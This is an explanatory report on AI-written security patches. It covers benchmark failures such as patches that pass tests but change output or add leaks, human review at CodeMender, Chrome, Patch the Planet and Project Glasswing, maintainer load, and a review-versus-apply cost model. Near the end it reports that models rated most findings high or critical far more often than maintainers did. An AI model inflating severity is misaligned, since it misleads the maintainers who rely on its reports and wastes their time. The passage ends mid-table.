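PHP's `range()` function builds a list of the values between two endpoints. It added the internal codes for the endpoints' types to decide whether both were strings. Some mixtures of types passed this test, and the function then tried to read a non-string value as a string.

The developers corrected this calculation, whereas the patch that rejects all mixed input adds a type check just before the unsafe read. Le and colleagues use that patch as an illustration and don't attribute it to any of their agents.

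PHP's existing tests probably miss the mistake because any call that reaches the added check would have reached the unsafe read in the old program, so the test suite was unlikely to contain a working example of such a call.

Existing tests were even less informative for the Go projects in the same study. All 62 patches that Claude Sonnet 4.0 wrote for them passed the existing tests, including 19 that didn't stop the crash.

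Some agents in PatchBench also wrote checks that were too broad and rejected valid input. Shen and colleagues found this less often than the opposite mistake, a check so narrow that it blocks little more than the reported input.

### Changing results without an error

The library assimp imports 3D models, which consist of points and the faces that join them. In one PatchBench task, a loop skipped any face with an invalid index but didn't advance its counter, which led to a buffer overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This prevented the overflow but changed the layout of the model and the number of faces that the library returned.

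A sanitizer reports no error here, because the patched program stays within its buffers and a wrong face count is still a valid number. The patch failed when Shen and colleagues compared the program's output with the reference version's.

Zhang and colleagues describe similar patches to AIxCC flaws, all of which had passed the build, the replay and the project's tests:

- **Image colours:** The image library libavif converts pixels from YUV, which stores brightness and colour separately, to the RGB format that screens use. The conversion of one pixel can depend on its neighbours. A patch handled these neighbours wrongly and produced incorrect colours at edges. A test that only opens an image and checks its size would miss this.
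- **Archive links:** Commons Compress had a flaw that let links inside an archive lead outside the folder where the user extracts it. The patch should only have checked where each link led, but it also rewrote relative links as absolute paths. Suppose a link called `current` points to `release-3`, and a user extracts the archive in `/tmp/build`. The link now points to `/tmp/build/release-3`, which works until someone moves the folder. A test that extracts the archive and immediately follows the link would pass.

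Zhang and colleagues list at least ten planted flaws for which an agent's patch changed the program's behaviour in a way the tests didn't cover. Four were in Wireshark. The agents used a model from early 2025, so agents using current models may do better. Even in 2025, competing systems correctly repaired four of the ten.

### Adding a new defect

An agent's patch for one of the shadowsocks overflows included an extra `break`, a C statement that immediately exits the current loop or `switch` block. This made part of the code that handles text encoding unreachable. Unreachable code can't cause a memory error, so a sanitizer had nothing to detect, and the project's tests evidently didn't check results that depended on it.

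In systemd, one patch for the dangling pointer mentioned earlier removed the call that freed the memory. This made the pointer safe to use but introduced a memory leak. Short tests rarely reveal a small leak, because the operating system reclaims the memory when the process ends. A leak detector can find it, but only if the build enables the detector and a test reaches the affected code.

In a program that runs for months, a memory leak can itself be a security flaw. If each request leaked 100 bytes and an attacker sent 10,000 requests a second, the program would lose 3.6 GB an hour until it ran out of memory.

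People also write patches that satisfy a checking tool but add a worse flaw. A contributor to a security mailing list suggested that anyone publishing a vulnerability should have their AI write a possible patch. May (2026) replied, in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, with a warning about Debian's 2006 patch to the cryptography library OpenSSL. A Debian maintainer had removed code because a memory checker warned that it used uninitialised data. This stopped the warnings but also removed nearly all the randomness from the keys that OpenSSL generated. Nobody disclosed the problem until 2008, and installing the corrected version didn't repair the weak keys, so users had to replace them.

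### How common each kind of damage is

The table gives the pass rates for the three PatchBench checks that detect damage to the program. For the last column, Shen and colleagues recalculated each agent's solved rate without comparing the final output, such as decoded values or generated files, with that of the reference version.

| Agent and model | No new sanitizer error | Passes unit tests | Keeps expected output | Passes all three | Rise in solved rate without the output comparison |
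|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 89.7% | 80.3% | 70.9% | 8.5 points |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 83.1% | 78.9% | 68.1% | 6.6 points |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.1% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 66.7% | 9.9 points |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93.9% | 74.6% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 11.3 points |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.2% | 68.5% | 60.6% | 51.6% | 4.7 points |
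| Average of all 11 agents | 95.7% | 79.9% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 8.1 points |

On average, 4.3% of the results had a new sanitizer error and 24.5% had the wrong output, nearly six times as many. Excluding RoboDuck, which did much worse than the others, wrong output was about eight times as common.

These averages probably understate the damage patches do. Buttercup wrote no patch for 23.5% of the tasks but passed the sanitizer check on 99.1%, so unpatched programs must have counted as passes. Codex's figures are more informative because it stopped the original crash in nearly every task. Its patches changed the program's output about ten times as often as they caused a new sanitizer error.

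The unit tests missed at least half of the output changes. On average, 36.6% of the results failed at least one of the three checks. New sanitizer errors (4.3%) and failed unit tests (20.1%) can account for at most 24.4 percentage points of that, so at least 12.2% of the results had the wrong output but passed the other two checks.

For someone deploying a patching system, the last column matters more than the unit-test failures, because a deployed system can reject patches that fail the unit tests but has no reference version to compare outputs with. Without that comparison, the average solved rate would have been 53.4% instead of 45.3%, so about 15% of the patches that passed every other check changed the program's output.

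Shen and colleagues attribute 15 of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison to a failure to find the faulty code, and the other three to conditions that were too broad. An unexpected change in output is therefore a reason to recheck the diagnosis as well as the new code.

New defects may be more common than the low rate of sanitizer errors suggests. The sanitizers in these tests detect errors such as reading outside a buffer, but not a removed permission check or a random number that a patch has made predictable. They also detect errors only on the inputs that the researchers ran. The partial fixes that the researchers later found by hand had passed because those fixes changed the program's state in ways the inputs didn't exercise.

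1Password's study, which looked for security flaws of any kind, also found changed behaviour more often than new vulnerabilities.

### When other software depends on the old behaviour

A change that looks harmless within a project can break other software that uses the project. According to Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb among programmers, once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, documented or not. The project's tests usually cover only the behavior its developers meant to guarantee, so they can all pass even when the change breaks another program.

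Even a correct patch can change behavior that users rely on. Suppose a monitoring tool has been sending 70-byte texts to the message program for years without visible harm. The right patch rejects them, and the tool stops working. The developers may be entitled to make that change, but they should tell users about it in the release notes, and an agent can't write that note if it doesn't know its patch has changed anything.

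Security releases spread such problems quickly because users have good reason to install them at once. Version 3.4.3 of rsync, a program that many people use for backups, fixed several vulnerabilities. Page (2026), in *'Please do not vibe f--- up this software'*, reports that incremental backups, which copy only what has changed, then began to fail for some users, who searched the project's history and found commits made with help from Claude.

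That doesn't show that Claude wrote the faulty code. OSnews' *Rsync opens the slopgates, regressions and bugs ensue*, a hostile article, blames AI-generated changes that added 16,000 lines to a codebase of about 65,000 and removed 6,000, all within a few weeks. It also quotes the developer, Andrew Tridgell, as saying that a flood of AI-generated security reports had forced him to strengthen the program's tests and defences quickly. Hardening on that scale could break unusual uses of rsync, whoever wrote the code.

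Regressions like these can also undo the security fix, because a user who goes back to the previous version to restore their backups brings back the vulnerabilities.

### Correct patches that conflict

Patching systems usually test each patch on its own copy of the original program. Two patches can each be correct alone and still cause a flaw when merged.

Suppose that the message program allocates memory for each login message and never releases it. The system mistakenly treats two reports of this leak as separate flaws and gives them to different agents. One agent releases the memory in the login handler, and the other releases it in the parsing routine:

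```c
void handle_login(char *msg) {
    /* ... */
    free(msg);            /* added by the first patch */
}

void parse(char *msg) {
    handle_login(msg);
    free(msg);            /* added by the second patch */
}
```

Either patch alone repairs the leak, but applying both makes the program free the same memory twice, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Because the patches change different functions, a merge tool can combine them without a warning, and the result compiles. Testing each patch separately would not reveal the error, but sending one login message to the merged program under a sanitizer would.

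*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of interference identified in research on software merging. The double free is an example of the last kind in the table.

| Kind of interference | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Both patches change the same line | The merge tool |
| Syntactic | Both patches add the same missing bracket in different places | The compiler |
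| Build | One patch renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name | The compiler or linker |
| Semantic | Both patches free the same memory | A test or review of the merged program |

Most of the available measurements cover textual conflicts, which do the least harm because they stop the merge. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that about 79% of pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge) from agents overlapped in time with others. The researchers replayed the merges of 747 pairs and found textual conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests were more likely to conflict.

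Neither rate is specific to security patches, which may conflict more often if several flaws are close together, as in the shadowsocks function with five overflows. The 2026 replay didn't run the merged programs, so it didn't measure how many clean merges contained a semantic conflict.

A system can reduce this risk by adding patches one at a time and rerunning all the checks on the combined program after each addition. The checks should include the inputs that triggered each flaw the earlier patches fixed. For 20 patches, this takes 20 rounds of testing, whereas testing every pair separately would take 190. At about eight minutes per build, as for Wireshark, the 20 builds alone would take 2.7 hours. Even then, the tests can reveal a conflict only if they run the code where the patches interact.

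### What happens to agents' changes after a merge

There is little direct evidence on how often projects have to revert or repair security patches written by agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) is the closest large study, but it covers code changes of every kind. It followed merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects, using data from December 2024 to July 2025, and looked for later changes that edited at least one of the same files and fixed a problem the first change had introduced.

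Within 30 days, 203 of 4,505 agent changes (4.5%) had received such a fix. To compare agents with people, the researchers used a shorter period that covered both groups, and in that period 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's changes received a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds that a change received a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

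So agents' changes probably needed more repairs, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Comparing within repositories doesn't make the tasks equally difficult, and the agents in the study are now more than a year old. A language model also classified most of the follow-up changes, although a person who checked a sample of the fixes it identified found that about 90% were real.

The 4.5% leaves out problems that nobody noticed within 30 days and repairs made in other files or in dependent software, so it doesn't estimate how many changes were wrong. It may also leave out changes that a project reverted, because the researchers counted only follow-ups classified as fixes.

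Reports about individual patches are more specific but don't give a failure rate. etn.se's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund* describes an AI-assisted patch for LiteLLM, software that connects companies' systems to AI models. Researchers at TrendAI bypassed it in less than a second. They also warn that an AI-written patch can disable the function it should protect, but the article gives no example.

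In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. These fixes were for problems that people found quickly. People may notice a failed backup within days, but they could easily miss an incorrect colour at the edge of an image or a slow memory leak for longer than the study lasted.

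## Deployed systems and human review before merging

Several organisations now use models to repair widely used software, and all of them have a person review each patch before it reaches users. The reviewer may be a paid developer of the program, an outside security engineer or a volunteer with a few spare hours a week.

| Effort | Who writes the patch | Who checks it first | Who decides to merge it |
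|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, on open-source projects | Google DeepMind's agent | Google DeepMind's researchers | The project's maintainers |
| Chrome | A fixing agent, for most flaws | A critic agent and test-writing agents | A Chrome developer |
| Patch the Planet | Security engineers using OpenAI's models, or the maintainers | The security engineers | The project's maintainers |
| Project Glasswing, on open-source projects | Usually the maintainers, sometimes starting from a model's draft | The maintainers | The maintainers |

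The operators mostly publish how many patches projects merged or how many flaws they fixed. Mistakes in a merged patch show up later, when a project reverts (removes) it, repairs a regression or has to fix the same flaw again. AppSec Santa, a security newsletter, looked for a company or researcher that had published a revert rate for AI-generated security fixes and found none.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind presented CodeMender in October 2025 as an agent that repairs newly found flaws and rewrites existing code to remove whole classes of them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and that the largest of these projects had 4.5 million lines of code. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and that the company was increasing submissions gradually so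 that it could act on maintainers' feedback.

The 72 appear to be fixes that projects accepted, but Google DeepMind didn't say how many it had submitted. Maintainers would have wasted little time on bad patches if it submitted 80, but would have rejected or ignored about three-quarters of the patches if it submitted 300. Google DeepMind also didn't say how many patches its own researchers had discarded, which would show how well the agent does without their review. Later accounts, such as Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, still use the October 2025 total.

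Google Cloud now sells CodeMender to companies for use on their own code, and promises to remove the bottleneck of manual verification while keeping developers "in the loop". It's hard to do both fully, because developers who approve patches without investigating them aren't much of a check, and investigating each patch keeps the bottleneck in place.

### Chrome's pipeline

The Chrome security team gave the most detailed public description of a working system in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), published on 30 July. A reported flaw goes through these steps:

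1. An automated triage system filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw, estimates its severity and assigns it to a developer.
2. A fixing agent writes several candidate patches.
3. A critic agent picks the best one and exchanges comments with the fixing agent, much as two programmers would in a code review.
4. Test-writing agents write tests for the patch and make sure that they work on all the platforms Chrome supports.
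5. A developer reviews the patch.

The arrangement that helped in Team Atlanta's 2026 test also had a critic choose among finished candidates. The fourth step may save the most human effort. Google says it spares developers up to weeks of work, because a test that passes on Windows may fail on Android for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major releases combined. SecurityWeek put the year's total at over 1,800 by the end of July, and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed another 230 fixes in Chrome 153 in September.

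These numbers show that the pipeline can handle a large volume, but they are much weaker evidence of the quality of its patches. The team was finding far more bugs than before, so the number of fixes would have risen even if people had written them all. Models now write candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, but Google doesn't say how many of the 1,072 fixes began that way or how much developers changed them. AppSec Santa points out that the announcement has no figures for reverts, regressions or patches that the critic rejected, but adds that this isn't evidence that Google shipped defective fixes.

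Google could probably produce such figures, because it monitors the release branch for new crashes and regressions. They would be especially useful now that Chrome is shortening the time between writing a fix and shipping it. An ordinary change takes weeks to reach most users, during which people running test versions may notice a problem. The team copies serious security fixes straight into the current release and is trialling two security releases a week. It has good reason to hurry, since attackers can study a fix as soon as it appears in Chrome's public code. But fewer people will have run the patched code before everyone gets it, so more depends on the developer's review.

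### Patch the Planet

OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits as part of Daybreak, its wider effort to use models for software defence. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers manually review every security issue before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the flaw, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They also write patches and submit them in the way the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide which to use.

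In the first week, Trail of Bits submitted 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and the projects merged 37. Some had nothing to do with vulnerabilities, such as one that clarified a confirmation message on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages. By early November, Trail of Bits' tracker covered 72 codebases.

| Status | Issues | Share of issues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
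| Confirmed but still without a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Patch still open | 207 | 10% |

Projects had therefore merged 70% of the patches. This is not an acceptance rate, because the merged and open patches add up to the full 679, with none recorded as rejected. Maintainers may never have rejected a patch, but it seems more likely that the tracker drops rejected patches or counts only the latest patch for each issue. The tracker also has no figures for reverts. The results come from engineers and models working together, so they don't show how the models' patches would have fared without the engineers.

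Trail of Bits publishes very favourable comments from maintainers. One says the findings came with working patches that needed only minor changes, and another says the project will take a while to get through them all. Trail of Bits chose the comments and doesn't name the maintainers, so they are weak evidence of typical results.

OpenAI's other Daybreak results are mostly discoveries, such as a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD kernel. In one case, Mozilla patched a Firefox vulnerability that GPT-5.5 had found two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own, which led five of the six entries that planned to attack Firefox to withdraw.

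### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and mainly aims to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that partner companies use the model Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, and that many also have it write patches. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company attaches any candidate patch its tools produce, labels where the patch came from, and offers to help turn it into a finished fix.

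Openwall (2026) preserved the May figures from the public dashboard, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The May count of reports without an independent check comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
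| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. A flaw counts as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whoever wrote it, so the 629 doesn't measure how good the model's own patches are. Anthropic doesn't say how many maintainers used the model's patches.

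Even the number of fixes is in dispute. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside it listed only 202 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity's count had reached 217 by November. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the mismatch against the public ledger.

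In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The age of the reports explains less in November, at least for flaws reported in spring. The explanation that maintainers are overloaded is consistent with the faster patching at companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product, which patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. Companies can also assign employees to review patches, while volunteer projects depend on someone choosing to do it.

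### Trials on live projects

Two earlier efforts tested patching systems on real, unfixed flaws. In one, researchers adapted AutoCodeRover, an agent that normally repairs bugs from a written description. OSS-Fuzz supplies a crashing input but no description, so their version ran the input, collected the code that executed, and gave the model information about data types. It produced plausible patches for 61% to 72% of a set of historical OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities.

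The researchers then tried unpatched vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had reported, and the agent did about as well. These vulnerabilities had no fixes to memorise, so the first result is less likely to have come from memorised fixes. Several widely used projects merged the agent's patches. A new flaw has no reference patch, so a maintainer's decision is often the best evidence available. But we can't tell from these merges how many patches the maintainers saw.

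The AIxCC final produced the other set of real flaws. Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. In *Hack to the Future*, an article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Woeste describes what happened when people reported the flaws to the projects. Woeste counts 27, perhaps because the two accounts group the flaws differently. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 before anyone reported them, so that maintainers would receive only proven bugs.

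Even so, some of the findings were of no use to the projects:

- Some projects had already fixed the flaw. The AIxCC teams had given them new fuzzing harnesses before the checking was complete, and the harnesses probably found the same bugs.
- OSS-Fuzz had already reported one of the flaws, but the project hadn't fixed it.
- Some findings fell outside a project's threat model, its description of which attacks it tries to prevent. Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents, tells its users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file. An input that causes an exception is therefore not a vulnerability in POI, although AIxCC's definition counted crashes of this kind.

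For the last group, a patch that stops POI from throwing an exception could pass the build, the replay and the project's tests. The maintainers could still reasonably reject it, because they would have to maintain extra code for a case that callers are already supposed to handle. Woeste suggests that systems check a finding against the project's documentation before reporting it.

The organisers offered patches with several of the reports, but Woeste doesn't say how many the maintainers accepted. She reports that FuzzingBrain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43, and projects have patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 vulnerabilities, nine of them now fixed, in 16 projects. She doesn't say whether the systems or the maintainers wrote the fixes for either team's findings.

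### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a maintainer of the message program receives the patch that adds a length check to the login handler. The patch comes with a triggering input and a test, and both behave as the submission says. A careful review has four parts.

The reviewer reproduces the flaw by building the old program with the right sanitizer and running the input. This can take an hour if the build is unfamiliar, but it shows that there is something to fix. AppSec Santa relays an example from the security company JFrog, which examined an advisory for the SQLite database. The advisory described a fix to a particular file, but that file hadn't changed between the two versions. An agent given that advisory would look for a bug that didn't exist, and might well change the code anyway.

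To find the cause, the reviewer traces the bad length back from the copy to the parsing routine, where it entered the program. The patch doesn't touch that routine. Someone who reads the patch first can easily skip this step, because the new check looks like a sensible fix for the crash. It may be better to read the crash report and decide where the fix should go before opening the patch.

The reviewer searches for **sibling paths**, which are other routes to the same mistake. Here, the reviewer looks for everything that calls the copying function and finds the status handler. The handler doesn't appear in the diff, which includes only the changed lines and a few around them. In larger programs, the sibling may be a separate function with similar code.

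**The reviewer has to judge the intended behaviour.** This requires knowing that the protocol allows texts of up to 64 bytes, and whether any important user relies on longer ones. Such knowledge is often undocumented. GitHub warns people who use its automatic fixes that the system "has no understanding of the programmer's intent" (quoted by AppSec Santa).

Reviewers also need to check the submitted test, because an agent that misunderstood the flaw may repeat the mistake in any test it writes.

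### Whether reviewing is cheaper than writing

If a reviewer has to do all this, the submitted patch may not save much work. People disagree about how much it saves. PentesterLab (2026) argues that a bare bug report leaves the maintainer to understand, reproduce and assess the flaw and to write the fix and the tests, while a good patch with tests makes the issue easier to review and merge. Others argue that most of the effort lies in understanding the flaw and the program, which a reviewer has to do anyway.

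An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a maintainer takes two hours to diagnose a flaw and one hour to write a fix with tests. Reading someone else's patch takes 20 minutes, but 40% of submitted patches are wrong, and the maintainer then has to write the fix anyway.

| | Maintainer writes the fix | Maintainer reviews a submitted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Poor bug report: two hours to diagnose | 3 hours | 2 hours 44 minutes |
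| Good bug report: one hour to diagnose | 2 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |

The patch saves 16 minutes in each case, while the better report saves an hour. If reading the patch took 40 minutes instead of 20, reviewing it would take slightly longer than writing the fix. The patch is worth more when the fix is long or needs tests on many platforms, as in Chrome, and when fewer patches are wrong. It's also worth more to a maintainer who doesn't know that part of the code well enough to write the fix quickly.

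A review that skips the diagnosis takes only 20 minutes, but with these numbers it would let through many of the wrong patches.

In June 2026, Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. With a good report, they evidently didn't need a model's patch, but they were experienced and unusually prompt, and one project is too little evidence to say whether other maintainers would need one.

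There is little direct evidence on how long reviews take. Zhang and colleagues had experts check Claude Code's 53 plausible AIxCC patches, which took a person-week, or about 45 minutes per patch. The contest organisers had documented those flaws, so a patch for an unfamiliar flaw might take longer to review, though a maintainer who knows the code might be faster. A useful experiment would give maintainers similar flaws with and without a candidate patch, and record how long they took and what mistakes they merged.

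### The load on maintainers

Reviewing many reports takes a long time even when each review is short. Google estimates that triaging a Chrome security report used to take between 5 minutes and half an hour or more. At that rate, the 3,225 Glasswing reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check would take maintainers between about 270 and 1,600 hours before anyone started on a fix. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Others told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's serious findings took two weeks on average to patch.

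The independent check removes some false reports, though perhaps fewer than expected. The security firms that Anthropic hired judged 94.2% of the findings they examined to be real, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity reports that Mythos produced five findings for curl, and the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

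Exaggerated severity ratings also waste time, because maintainers drop other work for flaws rated critical. Among the Glasswing findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate everything critical unless given guidance.

The people who do this work often have little funding. In an article for the Association for Computing Machinery's Technology Policy Council, summarised by Help Net Security, six authors accept that AI-written contributions may improve, but note that a person still has to assess the added volume. They also point out that the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million.

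Someone can filter the reports before they reach a project. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects. This only moves the work to people who are paid for it. Anthropic's dashboard shows the same limit. By November, its security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings that went through them. Anthropic says this human review sets the pace of the whole process.

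### What a submission can include

A patching system can do part of the reviewer's work in advance and present the results so that they are quick to check. The first four items below follow from the errors described in earlier sections, and the last two come from what the operators learned.

- **A way to reproduce the flaw.** This means the triggering input, the exact version, the build command and the sanitizer. Maintainers in Patch the Planet singled out correct reproducers as a reason they trusted the reports.
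- **Tests of both conditions.** One test should fail on the old program and pass on the new one. Others should cover valid input close to the new limit, such as texts of 63 and 64 bytes. A fuzzing harness for the repaired code will go on looking for the flaw after the merge.
- **The cause and the other places searched.** "I checked every caller of this function and found two" is a claim that a reviewer can confirm in a minute. If the system isn't sure of the cause, it should say so.
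- **Any change in behaviour.** The submission should list inputs that the program used to accept and now rejects, so that the maintainer can object or put a warning in the release notes.
- **The relevant part of the threat model.** If the project says which inputs it trusts, the submission should explain why the flaw still counts.
- **Where the patch came from.** Anthropic's policy is to label AI-discovered flaws and candidate patches as such. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the patch can look for the mistakes that models commonly make.

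Projects can make this easier by writing down what they consider a vulnerability. Trail of Bits reports that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false positives. Trail of Bits also recommends adding an AGENTS.md file that lists the documents models should read. Chrome's developers write SECURITY.md files for the same purpose, and a separate critic agent uses them to check reported flaws.

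The number of submissions matters as much as their quality, because even ten excellent patches in one afternoon can be too many for a single volunteer to review. Anthropic's policy is to contact a project before sending it a large batch and try to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain, with an exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

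## When applying a patch without review is worth the risk

While a patch waits for review, attackers can still exploit the flaw. A system that applies its own patches avoids the wait, but some of those patches will leave the flaw open or break the program. Even the best agents in Team Atlanta's 2026 test got about a fifth of their plausible patches wrong. Applying a patch first and reviewing it afterwards can still do less harm than waiting, provided that someone does review it.

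### How soon attacks begin

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a mean time to exploitation of −7 days from the annual report of Mandiant, Google's security firm. The figure is negative because attackers, on average, began using a flaw a week before a patch for it existed. When attacks are already under way, each day of review prolongs them. But the average leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't show how likely attackers are to exploit a typical flaw found by a fuzzer.

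US federal agencies usually have three weeks to fix a flaw on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is enough time for a ten-day review. Occasionally they have only 24 hours, which is too short for such a review.

A recent case in PHP shows how the risk from an unpatched flaw can change over time. According to a timeline reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the security company Wiz reported flaws on 24 August that let an attacker run code on WordPress and Drupal sites without logging in. The PHP team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Exploit code was circulating the same day. Before the release, the main danger was that someone else would find the flaws. Afterwards, any site that hadn't updated faced attackers with ready-made code. A correct generated patch could have fixed the flaws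 weeks earlier.

Sometimes the delay comes after the patch is written. The Linux maintainers' fix for Copy Fail, one of the six flaws in 1Password's study, is dated 26 March 2026. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) includes a US government assessment, dated 29 April, that lists exploitation as active. On 30 April, a user posted an exploit link in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 kernel* (2026). Red Hat released updates on 4 May, 39 days after the date on the fix. Writing the patch faster would not have helped Red Hat's customers, because the fix already existed and they were waiting for it to be delivered.

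Many other flaws still have no patch. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the project's findings had a patch, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to explain it. By November, only 12% had one. Team Atlanta's findings did better, with nine of 25 fixed, and OpenSSF reports that maintainers have confirmed another eight and are now fixing them.

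### How often people's own fixes fail

Human fixes aren't always correct either, so a fair comparison sets automated patches against the ones maintainers release. Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) covered more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way.

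Those rates are well below the error rates for generated patches, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. A study of past fixes can count only the faults that someone later noticed, whereas researchers deliberately searched for faults in the generated patches. The human fixes had also passed whatever review their projects required, so their error rates are a better measure of the faults that remain after review than of the faults in people's first drafts.

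The blog flyingpenguin, in its attack on 1Password's study, makes the much stronger claim that the first human fix was defective in both projects where a human fix could be checked, the Linux kernel and freenginx.

For the kernel, this is partly right. On 3 April, syzbot, which fuzzes Linux automatically, reported a read outside a buffer in the code that the Copy Fail fix had changed. Herbert Xu, who wrote the fix, replied in *[PATCH] crypto* (2026) that it looked like "an old bug exposed by a recent change". A loop could process one page of memory too many. Xu traces the error to an earlier overhaul of memory management in *crypto*, the commit that corrected the loop. The function was already reassigning pages in August 2017, when Mueller (2017) made another change to it in *crypto*.

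The Copy Fail fix exposed the off-by-one error but probably didn't create it, as accounts of 1Password's study suggest. The same may be true of the 248 generated patches that contained the error. The difference hardly matters to users. Mondoo, a security company, lists the off-by-one as a separate vulnerability with a severity of 7.8, the same as Copy Fail's.

The fix also exposed a second old bug. Xu posted a correction in syzbot's *general protection fault in aead_recvmsg* within eleven hours of the crash report. But on 14 April, Walter (2026) noted in *6.18.22* that this stable kernel version included the Copy Fail fix without that correction. A stable-kernel maintainer replied that the correction should arrive two releases later. AlmaLinux's *Update CVE-2026-31431 patch to include more upstream commits* eventually combined ten kernel changes, some of them groundwork rather than corrections.

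The freenginx half of the claim is unconfirmed. The blog flyingpenguin says that the maintainers of freenginx, a fork of nginx, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a client crash the server. It doesn't cite a commit or bug report. Trail of Bits lists freenginx among the projects in the first week of Patch the Planet but doesn't mention the patch.

Even if both claims were entirely correct, two cases chosen for other reasons wouldn't be enough to estimate a failure rate. The kernel case is more useful for showing how soon a bad patch can be noticed, which matters as much as how often patches are bad. A fuzzer found both problems eight days after the date on the fix, and the maintainer who understood the code corrected them quickly.

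### A simple cost model

A rough calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. If an organisation waits for review, it pays for the attack risk during the delay and for the reviewer's time:

*Cost of waiting = daily risk × days of delay × loss + review*

If it applies the patch at once, it pays for the patches that leave the flaw open and for those that break something:

*Cost of applying = share that leave the flaw × daily risk × days until noticed × loss + share that break something × cost of breakage*

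If someone reviews the patch after it is live, the review adds to the total cost. Writing the patch costs too little to matter. In 1Password's study, an attempt and its validation cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a successful attack is 0.001 a day and that such an attack costs $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 a day. Review costs $1,000 and takes ten days. A fifth of the patches leave the flaw open, and a fifth break something, which costs $20,000 each time.

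| Policy | Attacks | Breakage | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten days for review | $10,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
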